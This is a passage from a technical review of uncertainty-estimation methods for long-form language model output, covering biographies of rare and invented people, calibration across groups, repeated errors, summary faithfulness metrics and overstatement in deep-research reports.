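Part of the drop could come from the labels, because Wikipedia has little about obscure people and may not support a true claim about them. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about people in the two rarest classes and found that three were true. If 10% of the unsupported claims in the rarest class were true, its precision would be about 24% instead of 16%, which is still very low.

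Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that precision was generally higher and Luq's uncertainty lower for better-known people. GPT-4 was the exception, as both measures changed little. It answered every request about people in the three most frequent classes, but declined about 25% of those about rare people and 30% of those about very rare ones.

Newer models make fewer errors overall, which limits how far precision can fall for rare people. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's 500-word biographies of 183 people had an average precision of 90.5%. Even if a fifth of those people were very rare and all the errors were in their biographies, precision for that group would still be about 52%.

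*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes a small test in which DeepSeek Flash gave five claims about each of 20 people from the FActScore list. Wikipedia had enough information to confirm or contradict 88 of the 100 claims. A second model marked 20 claims as contradicted, but manual checks overturned 15 of those labels. The five remaining errors are too few to compare rare people with famous ones, and a model that needs only five claims per person can choose ones that are likely to be correct. The test does show that a checker's mistakes can outnumber the real errors when a model is this accurate.

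Rarity also seems to change where errors fall within a text. Spataru and colleagues used drift scores to measure how cleanly a biography divides into a true part and a false part. The scores formed a single bell-shaped cluster for very frequent people, but increasingly split into two clusters for rarer people. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes gets a few facts right and then goes wrong, which gives a high score, and sometimes has such vague knowledge that it mixes true and false claims throughout, which gives a low score.

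The drift score could produce a similar split because it depends heavily on whether the first claim is true. If only four of a biography's 40 claims are true, the score is 0.96 when the first claim is one of them, but 0.63 when the first true claim comes third and the others are spread out. One correct opening claim, such as a nationality, can move a text from the low cluster to the high one. Plotting the scores again with several claims required on each side would show whether there really are two kinds of biography.

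### When a score mostly measures fame

A response-level score can easily look good on a test set with many rare names. Suppose the people in the set are grouped by fame into five equally large classes, with average factual precision of 16%, 32%, 48%, 64% and 80%, and a standard deviation of 20 points within each class. A score that depended only on the class would have a correlation of −0.75 with factual precision, but it would be useless for choosing between two biographies of equally famous people.

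Luq's coefficients on the six models ranged from −0.60 to −0.85, but they don't by themselves show that Luq measures more than fame. Zhang and colleagues' second test, on disease descriptions, has the same problem because they chose 36 diseases from each of five frequency classes, from diabetes to an eye growth called pinguecula.

The test of selective answering with Luq raises a similar doubt, because a count of page views might have done about as well without any sampled responses. Dropping the 15% of GPT-3.5's biographies with the highest Luq scores raised average precision by 6.7 points, from 68.3% to 75.0%. In the 2023 results for ChatGPT, which ran on a version of the same model, dropping 15% of all biographies, taken only from the rarest class, would have raised average precision from 58.3% to about 66%. This assumes that the rarest class made up at least 15% of the biographies and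 had an average precision of 16%.

The GPT-4 results are some evidence that Luq measures more than rarity. GPT-4's precision hardly varied with the subject's fame, yet Luq still had a coefficient of −0.60. This was the weakest of the six coefficients, as one would expect if rarity inflated the others, but it is far from zero. A few biographies with unusually high uncertainty may account for part of it, since the rank correlation was only −0.45.

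Correlations can also fall on equally famous subjects when the score is just as accurate about each text. Suppose a score equals a text's share of false claims plus random noise. With $\sigma_p$ for the standard deviation of precision and $\sigma_n$ for that of the noise, the size of the correlation is

$$|r| = \frac{\sigma_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

In the five-class example, $\sigma_p$ is about 0.30. If $\sigma_n$ is 0.25, the correlation is −0.77. For famous people alone, $\sigma_p$ might be 0.10, and the correlation would be −0.37.

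This may partly explain the poor results that Bouchard and colleagues reported on science and geography, since their subjects were the ones with the longest Wikipedia articles. A direct test would add little-known mountains and nerves to the set, sampled evenly by page views, and repeat the biography test with famous people only. Chemical elements wouldn't help, because there are only 118 and the set already has 100 of them. If the range of how well known the subjects are explains the results, correlations should rise when little-known subjects are added and fall when the biographies cover only famous people. If biographies still gave much better results than mountains with the same page views, something else would be the cause.

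Researchers could report the correlation within each frequency class next to the overall figure. This check doesn't require generating new text, because the FActScore list already labels each person's class.

### Thresholds fitted to other people

Suppose again that a threshold catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Then 90% of the unflagged claims would be true for the best-known people, where ChatGPT's precision is 80%, but only 30% would be true for the least known, where its precision is 16%. A user who had learned from celebrity biographies to trust unflagged claims would be badly misled about a local politician.

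Calibration is meant to prevent this, but a method that is accurate on average can still be wrong for particular groups. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested this on biographies of 8,541 people, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. They took the people's names from questions put to Google and the matching Wikipedia articles. They then formed 77 overlapping groups from Wikidata attributes such as sex, using each attribute alone and in pairs. They fitted each calibration method on 80% of the people, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

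One of the methods, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve that maps raw scores to probabilities. The group-aware version adds a term for each group. The table shows Llama's typical gap, in percentage points, between confidence and the share of true claims, first over all people and then in the worst group. The figures are square roots of the average squared errors that Liu and Wu report.

| Raw score | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Group-aware version |
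|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 57 / 65 | 1.5 / 24 | 1.2 / 8 |
| P(True) | 34 / 45 | 1.9 / 25 | 1.5 / 8 |
| Verbalized confidence | 13 / 26 | 1.1 / 26 | 1.5 / 9 |

When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, the squared error after Platt scaling was about 263 times as large in the worst group as overall, which makes the typical gap about 16 times as large. For verbalized confidence, calibration cut the overall gap from 13 points to 1 but did not reduce it in the worst group.

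The worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, particularly if it is small. But the group-aware version removed most of the excess using corrections learned from data on other people, which it couldn't have done if the excess were just noise in the test set.

Good calibration within groups doesn't make the confidences informative. After the group-aware correction, Llama's worst Brier score in any group was between 0.235 and 0.250, depending on the raw confidence score used. That is little or no better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every claim a confidence of 50%.

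Liu and Wu also tested conformal prediction, which here removes low-confidence claims until everything left in a biography is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Across all people, the share of biographies with only correct claims left almost exactly matched the chosen probability. Within groups, the two differed by as much as 0.1 on average in some settings. Group-aware versions reduced these differences, but by less than they had reduced the calibration errors.

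This study groups people by personal attributes, so the results show that calibration can fail for a subgroup, but they don't establish how much rarity contributes. Grouping people by page views would be a simple extension. The people in the study also appear in popular searches or related articles, so a sample with more obscure people might well show larger gaps.

### People who don't exist

An invented person is the extreme case of a rare subject, because every specific claim about them is false. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) asked four open models about 77 such names. More than half were slight misspellings, such as "Albert Einstan". Others recombined parts of real names, such as "Donald Robinette Biden Jr.", and a few came from games or cartoons.

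A response counted as good if it either declined the request or identified the right person and gave correct facts. The AUROC in this test therefore measures how well a score separates good responses from fabrications. The researchers sampled five responses of up to 100 tokens for each name, and a language model labeled them.

| Score | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B | ChatGLM3 6B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
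| Entropy of the response | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Same, length-normalized | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Sequence probability of each claim, averaged | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| RU, for whole responses | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Scores from whole responses were about as accurate as guessing on Llama. Averaging scores over claims helped on three of the four models. Adding 50 questions about real people had no consistent effect. The claim average rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on Llama and fell from 0.86 to 0.72 on ChatGLM3.

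RU, the researchers' own method, is hard to compare with the others. It uses a classifier to detect refusals and a Wikidata search to look for the person, then sorts responses into refusals, corrected answers and fabrications. For refusals and corrected answers, the uncertainty score is one minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For fabrications, it is the geometric mean itself. If a refusal and a fabrication both have a mean of 0.9, their uncertainty scores are 0.1 and 0.9. The token probabilities are identical, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the sorting, which draws on an outside source of facts. Among fabrications, RU also gives lower uncertainty to responses with less probable tokens, when an uncertainty score should do the opposite.

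The distribution of fabrication rates across names had two peaks, which suggests that a model tended either to handle a name correctly nearly every time or to fabricate nearly every time. A sampling-based method therefore can't count on a few refusals among the samples as a warning, so it has to rely on the invented details differing from one sample to the next.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

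The details often differ between samples. The sampled biographies of Jonathan Haagensen gave two birthplaces and three birth dates, and any method that compares facts between samples would flag them. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors transient and attributes them to missing knowledge about a subject. Its other category, stubborn errors, covers false answers that a model repeats across samples with high confidence.

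A model that lacks knowledge about an obscure person may still give the same wrong answer each time, so checking whether its answers vary can miss the error. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" every time, when the correct answer is football.

Comparing samples probably catches fewer false claims when there are few plausible answers. A model that knows only an athlete's Japanese name might guess baseball 80% of the time, so three samples would all give baseball about half the time. A guessed birth date could fall on any of thousands of days, so two samples would rarely match. In biographies, false nationalities and professions would therefore be harder to catch than false dates.

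In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly tested guessing from names. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on descriptions of some of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. Several detection methods, including perplexity and token entropy, worked well when $\rho$ was 0 and much worse when it was 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high $\rho$, and larger models did no better.

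A guess based on a person's surname can be well calibrated. If 90% of people with a certain surname were born in Russia, 90% confidence in a Russian birthplace is right on average. For the other 10%, most of the model's samples will repeat the same false claim.

Wang and colleagues also tested four larger models, including GPT-5, on short factual questions. Agreement across ten runs and self-rated confidence were both higher when the subject and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is weak evidence on its own, because such answers are probably also more often right. Stronger evidence is that detection methods got steadily worse for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B as this overlap increased. At the highest level of overlap, most methods were barely better than guessing.

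A model can also confuse an obscure person with a better-known one who has a similar name. In the annotations by Min and colleagues, a request about John Estes produced a biography of William Estes, an actor in the television series *Blue Bloods*. If every sample describes the same wrong person, the samples will agree. *Why Don't You Know?* found something similar with questions that left out necessary context. Models nearly always settled on one reading and answered consistently, so uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. In a small test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, uncertainty methods also lost accuracy on such questions.

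*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder it is to find errors that a model repeats. It called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled responses meant the same as the model's main answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of short questions. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

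| Method | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since samples that all share a meaning get the lowest possible score. Token probability and P(True) don't compare samples, so their losses show that repeated errors also look more like correct answers in other ways.

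Darshan and colleagues acknowledge the same circularity in their comparison. They counted an error as repeated if at least two of three samples agreed, and disagreement between samples detected such errors with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55. They kept the same groups of errors and measured differences in wording or embeddings between whole responses instead. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set, though by a smaller margin. These measures still compare the same samples, so they are only partly independent of the definition of a repeated error.

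On PopQA, a set of short questions that includes obscure subjects, repeated errors made up 59% to 65% of the errors for three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16% for a fourth, Dream 7B. Their share may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more.

A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had repeated one. The overlap could be higher for guesses based on names, since models trained on similar text should learn similar associations.

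These measurements all come from short questions. In a biography, samples may repeat one error but differ on others. If every sample called Noto a baseball player, the teams and seasons would probably still differ, and a response-level score could correctly rate the whole text as doubtful. A claim-level score based on agreement would flag the invented teams but not the wrong profession that led to them.

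## Summaries and research reports

A model that summarizes a news article has the facts in its prompt, so the rarity of the subject should matter much less than for a biography written from memory. But summaries cause other problems for uncertainty scores. Whether a statement counts as an error depends on the source text, and one text can have many acceptable summaries. Quality is also a matter of degree, since a summary can be faithful throughout and still miss the main point.

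Even a true statement can count as an error if it contradicts the passage being summarized. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary that describes water as odorless is unfaithful to that passage. A model that knows water is odorless may write this with high probability in every sample, so the uncertainty score will be low. The test will record a missed error, even though the low score correctly predicted that the statement was true.

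FaithBench had experts label 660 summaries by ten models, mostly summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. The experts marked passages as unwanted, benign (supported by common knowledge or logic) or questionable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted passage in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When benign and questionable passages were also counted, its rate rose to 84%, the seventh-lowest. The experts also found borderline cases hard. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for clearly faithful and clearly unwanted summaries but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class.

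### Three acceptable summaries of one text

Take this invented news item:

> Engineers found cracks in two piers of Mill Bridge in November. On Tuesday the council voted to close the bridge for eight months from March. Repairs will cost £4 million.

Suppose an editor's reference summary is "Mill Bridge will close for eight months." The table compares four other summaries with it, using ROUGE-L, the measure of shared word order described earlier.

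| Summary | Faithful to the source | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mill Bridge will close in March for eight months. | Yes | 0.88 |
| B. Mill Bridge needs £4 million of repairs. | Yes | 0.29 |
| C. Engineers found cracks in two piers of Mill Bridge. | Yes | 0.25 |
| D. Mill Bridge will close in March for eight weeks. | No | 0.75 |

A, B and C are all acceptable, but none entails another. If a model writes each once, the semantic entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest value possible with three samples. If the model misreads the item and writes D three times, the semantic entropy is zero.

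A, B and C disagree because the news item has three points worth reporting. A football result has only one, so its summaries would mostly agree. Across a mixed set of articles, a score based on disagreement would partly rank the articles by how many newsworthy points they contain, which may be unrelated to errors in the summaries.

This kind of variety is harder to handle than differences in wording. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was pursued by the kitty". An entailment classifier can group those two sentences, but it shouldn't group A, B and C. Counting contradictions would correctly find none among A, B and C, but it would also find none among three copies of D.

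*Why Don't You Know?* gives the best estimate of how much accuracy uncertainty methods lose when several answers are acceptable, because it compares questions with one right answer to questions with several while keeping topic and answer length comparable. When several answers were right, PRR fell by 0.16 for both semantic entropy and sequence probability. It fell the most, by 0.35, for stated confidence, even though that method doesn't compare samples. Each of those questions had only a short list of valid answers, and a summary has far more acceptable versions, so the loss on summaries could well be larger.

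### Question answering and one-sentence summaries

The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues allows a direct comparison, because it tests the same methods on the same two models across question answering, German-to-English translation and summaries of BBC articles from XSum. The table gives PRR for Stable LM 2 12B, then for Mistral 7B, with the quality measure in brackets.

| Score | TriviaQA (AlignScore) | CoQA (AlignScore) | Translation (COMET) | XSum (AlignScore) | XSum (ROUGE-L) |
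|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.45 | −0.09 / 0.06 | −0.24 / 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.02 / −0.15 | 0.20 / −0.19 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.51 | −0.41 / −0.33 | 0.00 / 0.07 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.07 |
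| Degree matrix, using entailment | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| P(True) | 0.13 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.09 / 0.03 | −0.25 / −0.19 | −0.10 / 0.00 |

Nearly all the scores based on token probabilities fail on summaries. Mean token entropy was among the better scores on trivia, but it ranked summaries worse than chance for both models when quality was measured with AlignScore. By the same measure, semantic entropy and the degree matrix had a PRR of about 0.30. That is around half their PRR on trivia but close to their PRR on CoQA, so they still worked to some extent even though a text can have many acceptable summaries.

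Length can't explain why sequence probability worked well on the translations but not on the summaries. XSum summaries are single sentences, and the reference summaries average about 30 tokens, compared with 33 for the reference translations. Sequence probability also reached 0.35 and 0.47 on school mathematics, where reference solutions average 129 tokens. Correcting for length gained no more than 0.03 on the XSum summaries.

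But the grading may be part of the problem. The summaries averaged an AlignScore of only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, while answers to the trivia questions averaged 0.69 and 0.74. If every summary scored either 0 or 1, only about 60 of Stable LM's 2,000 summaries and 140 of Mistral's would be good, and PRR would depend almost entirely on where those few fell in the ranking. The benchmark compares each output with a reference, so summaries like B and C may have scored close to zero despite being faithful. Many of the summaries may also have been poor, since neither model had instruction tuning and neither got worked examples for this task.

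Vashurin and colleagues also grouped outputs from all the tasks by length. Sequence probability's PRR fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210 characters. The degree matrix seemed unaffected, with a PRR of 0.64 for the shortest outputs and 0.63 for the longest, and it reached 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters.

That 0.78 seems to overstate how well the degree matrix works, because the method never exceeded 0.31 on any single set of translations or summaries graded by AlignScore. Pooling the tasks probably explains the difference. The translations had an average AlignScore above 0.8 and the summaries below 0.1, so a method can do well on the combined set just by giving summaries higher uncertainty than translations. Pooling claims from several biographies creates the same problem. The researchers recommend methods based on several samples for longer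 outputs. The results on individual sets support this for summaries, but with Mistral, mean token entropy did better than semantic entropy on translations graded by COMET.

### Rankings that change with the quality measure

In the Mill Bridge example, summary D is unfaithful but scores much higher on ROUGE-L than B or C, so an uncertainty method that correctly flagged D would be marked down for it. In a real case from the benchmark, conditional pointwise mutual information, a score that accounts for how probable the summary would be without the source, had a PRR of 0.61 on Stable LM's summaries when quality was measured by ROUGE-L, the best of any method, but only 0.04 when it was measured by AlignScore.

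He et al. examined this problem with 14 uncertainty methods and 31 measures of summary quality, covering relevance, consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and overall quality. The table gives PRR for three of the methods on Llama 2's summaries of emails. All its measures except ROUGE-L are meant to assess consistency. SummaC and UniEval are trained evaluators, and GPT-3.5 graded the summaries with either the email or the reference summary in its prompt.

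| Quality measure | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| SummaC | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| UniEval | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, given the email | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, given the reference | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Among the six methods with published results for all 31 measures on these emails, P(True) ranked last by ROUGE-L and first by SummaC. The score for sequence probability ranged from −0.30 to 0.21 across the measures. A paper reporting only one measure could therefore present sequence probability as moderately useful or as worse than random.

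Some of these swings must be noise, because the researchers ran each experiment only once and many of the values are close to zero. But noise wouldn't explain a PRR of −0.38, and the results still disagree when we compare only consistency. The two GPT-3.5 rows differ only in the text given to the grader, yet sequence probability goes from better than random to worse than random.

He et al. recommend using several uncorrelated measures. This would expose a result that depends on a single measure, but it wouldn't settle which measure is right. Human ratings might, but the uncertainty methods performed poorly against them. On 100 dialogue summaries that people had annotated for seven aspects of quality, the methods had difficulty getting a positive PRR. This is a small sample, but it fits the poor results on RAGTruth, where people had also labeled the errors.

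### Reports written from many pages

Several companies now offer "deep research" systems, which search the web, read pages and write a long report with citations. Nobody seems to have applied sequence probability, semantic entropy or similar scores to such reports and compared them with errors in the claims. Most work on the confidence of these systems still measures it on answers to questions. *DualStake* (2026), for instance, asks a search agent for its confidence after each retrieval and again after its final answer. One reason for the focus on answers is that standard calibration measures need a right-or-wrong label for each output, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

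*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) comes closest to attaching confidence to a report. Its system plans the sections, has a search model answer narrow questions for each one, and assembles the results. The search model updates a confidence score as it reads. On a set of difficult search questions, its normalized calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o.

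The researchers offer only examples for the reports themselves, and call calibration there "largely infeasible" without definitive reference answers. They observe that confidence was higher for claims about numbers and scientific facts than for claims about policy or philosophy. That could be good calibration, but a model that assigned confidence by type of claim, regardless of the evidence, would produce the same pattern. One of their examples gives some reason for doubt, because the model's confidence rose from 3 to 8 after it opened a page about an investor's principles, although the only text it received was a line already in the search results.

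### Claims stronger than their sources

A report also expresses confidence through its wording. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often reports state conclusions more strongly than the cited sources allow. A program extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, it collects supporting evidence from the cited documents, then searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A language model compares the conclusion with all this evidence and scores the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as material, and 4 or more as severe.

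One conclusion was that models based on self-attention are less prone to overfitting. It scored 4 because the cited evidence included cases where such models overfit more when training data was scarce.

The table combines the results from four sets of research questions.

| System | Reports | Conclusions | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 124 | 814 | 26% | 2% |
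| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 125 | 824 | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 125 | 839 | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 125 | 819 | 56% | 6% |
| QUEST | 121 | 759 | 61% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 125 | 777 | 63% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 123 | 842 | 91% | 33% |

These rates count overstated conclusions, which may still be true, so they aren't rates of false claims. The program also examines only six or seven conclusions per report, not every date and figure. The rates are uncertain too, because in a check of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. If that share held for every system, people would confirm material overstatement in about 17% of Luna's conclusions and 57% of Gemini's, plus any the model missed.

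Within each system, longer reports contained only slightly more overstatement (rank correlation 0.12). How much the system had read mattered more. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so both relied mostly on search snippets, which may leave out a study's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match their wording to the evidence, or both. For Luna, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 23% with the documents, to 26% with the instructions and to 12% with both. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 61% to 51%, 44% and 25%, respectively.

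This kind of error would probably be hard for short-answer methods to detect. If every snippet leaves out the same limitation, sampled reports will tend to agree on an overstated conclusion. Token probabilities may not help either, since a phrase such as "definitively proves" can be probable just because the model often writes that way. Both predictions are untested.

### Obstacles to a direct test

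Getting accurate labels is the most serious obstacle. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports, including some whose correct labels were already known. Without assistance, the specialists labeled only 60.8% of these known claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of auditing proposed labels and the reasons for them. Under the earlier formula, which assumes random label errors and balanced data, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.59 with the unassisted labels and 0.83 with the audited ones.

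Checking citations is easier than checking facts, but it only shows whether a source supports a claim. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that a cited page can support a false claim and that some claims have no citation. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) grades each pair of claim and source as full, partial or no support, so anyone computing AUROC, which needs binary labels, must first decide how to count partial support.

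Some of the disagreement between sampled reports would also come from the search engine, because two runs may read different pages. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the open research agent in the table above, reports that a search engine gave noticeably different results for the same query within a short interval. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well models organize research papers, found very little variation between three runs when the input was fixed and more when the systems did their own searching.

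A test could keep the documents fixed and resample only the writing. This would isolate uncertainty about how to interpret the documents, but it would miss errors caused by finding the wrong ones. Repeating the test with the search resampled too would show how much the search and the writing each contribute.

### Which findings from biographies apply to reports

The problems caused by the number of claims should also affect long reports. A single right-or-wrong label, an average over tokens and strict grouping by meaning should all be even less informative for a report of several thousand words than for a biography.

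The correlations measured on biographies can't be carried over to research reports. The biographies were written from memory, and details invented that way often differ between samples. A research system can copy a wrong figure from a page with high probability, and repeat it in every sample that uses the page. Agreement between samples then depends on which pages the system found as well as on what the model learned in training. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a study in which a single misleading document led to false conclusions in finished reports.

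The effect of a claim's position on its accuracy is uncertain. Accuracy fell later in GPT-4o's biographies. This seems to have happened mainly because the model ran out of well-known facts, which should matter less for a system that can search again. But some models' long summaries were less well supported by the source toward the end, even when it was in the prompt.

Rare subjects will probably remain difficult. In 2023, PerplexityAI was less precise on little-known people even though it searched the web. Current systems search far more thoroughly, but there may be only one or two pages about an obscure person, and every sampled report would then repeat any mistakes on those pages.

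## What scoring claims one by one repairs

Splitting a biography or report into claims produces texts about as short as the answers the original methods were built for. Each claim is either true or false, and has few other tokens to dilute an error. If length and the mixture of true and false claims were the only problems, the original methods should work about as well on these claims as on trivia questions.

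### Finding a question for each claim

A short-answer method scores an answer to a question, but a claim taken from a biography doesn't come with a question. Bakman and colleagues tried three ways of supplying one. The table shows each one applied to the claim "Rembrandt was born in Leiden".

| Approach | Question | Answer to score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Tell me a bio of Rembrandt. | The claim |
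| Written question | Where was Rembrandt born? | The claim |
| Fresh answer | Where was Rembrandt born? | The model's new answer, such as "Leiden" |

The fresh-answer approach gives a claim the highest possible uncertainty if the new answer disagrees with it, for example by naming Amsterdam.

The researchers tested 19 methods on Llama 3 8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini, because the other three need access to a model's internal states. Each model wrote 50 biographies and answered 50 LongFact questions on subjects such as companies and historical events. The automatic checker SAFE used Google searches to label the resulting 5,883 claims. PRR was generally highest with fresh answers and lowest with the original prompt. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always raised PRR further, but it stayed clearly below the same methods' PRR on TriviaQA.

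The original prompt was bound to work badly for methods such as semantic entropy, which depends only on the question and so gives every claim in a biography the same score.

Bakman and colleagues suggest that scoring a fresh answer helps because the model generated that answer itself, whereas GPT-4o-mini had reworded the claims. That may matter for token probabilities. But the semantic entropy of "Where was Rembrandt born?" is the same whichever answer is scored, so any gain for semantic entropy must come from checking the new answer against the claim.

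### The remaining gap to trivia questions

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for these methods, measures the gap using the same two models and equally large sets of biography claims. The table gives PRR for six of its methods. The attention score is computed from the model's attention weights, and LARS is a small model trained on labeled answers.

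| Score | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: claims | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | GPT-4o-mini: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| LARS | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Attention score | 0.09 | 0.26 | – | – |

Splitting long answers into claims doesn't restore the accuracy these methods have on short answers, but it seems to recover a good part of what was lost. Averaged over every method with results on both trivia and claims, PRR falls from 0.54 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.63 to 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama falls from 0.80 on trivia to 0.68 on claims, losing about 40% of its margin over guessing. When Agnimo and colleagues scored whole long answers, semantic entropy lost nearly 80% of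 that margin. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different.

Labeling errors could account for much of the remaining gap. If SAFE mislabeled 16% of the claims at random and half the claims were false, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.70, close to the 0.68 observed. The same error rate would lower the AUROC for LARS from 0.86 to about 0.75, but it fell to 0.68. Bakman and colleagues trained LARS on TriviaQA and two other sets of short questions, so some of its drop may come from unfamiliar questions.

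The results on claims are also oddly similar. Llama's PRRs run from 0.22 to 0.46 on claims, compared with 0.09 to 0.78 on trivia, and the attention score improved even though it was nearly useless on trivia. Yaldiz and colleagues don't specify how they applied the methods to claims. If they used fresh answers, the agreement check would explain both results, since it gives every method the same extra information. Suppose the check flags a share $a$ of false claims and $b$ of true ones, and the score is otherwise random. Then

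$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The attention score's AUROC on claims was 0.64. The check alone would produce that AUROC if it flagged 50% of false claims and 21% of true ones. Testing the check by itself would show how much the old scores add.

### Two tests of asking questions

Farquhar and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2024. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. The researchers extracted 150 claims and labeled them by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's uncertainty score was the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, averaged over its questions.

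This score had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. It was also the best guide to which claims to discard, up to about the first 20%, after which P(True) was slightly better.

The sample is small. If a third of the claims were false, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09, and more if errors about the same person cluster. The approach beat two alternatives, but the experiment has no short-answer results for GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy the approach restored.

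Mixing the claim in with the new answers can give two claims the same score even when one is much more doubtful than the other. The entropy is 0.56 if all three answers agree with one another but contradict the claim, and it is also 0.56 if two answers support the claim and one doesn't.

Bouchard and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on their five newer models. For each claim, they wrote one question, sampled six answers and measured how consistent the answers were. They also tested a method without questions, which checked whether ten other sampled responses to the original prompt entailed the claim. The table gives claim-level AUROC for biographies, then for science and geography.

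| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment by whole responses | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| Non-contradiction by whole responses | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
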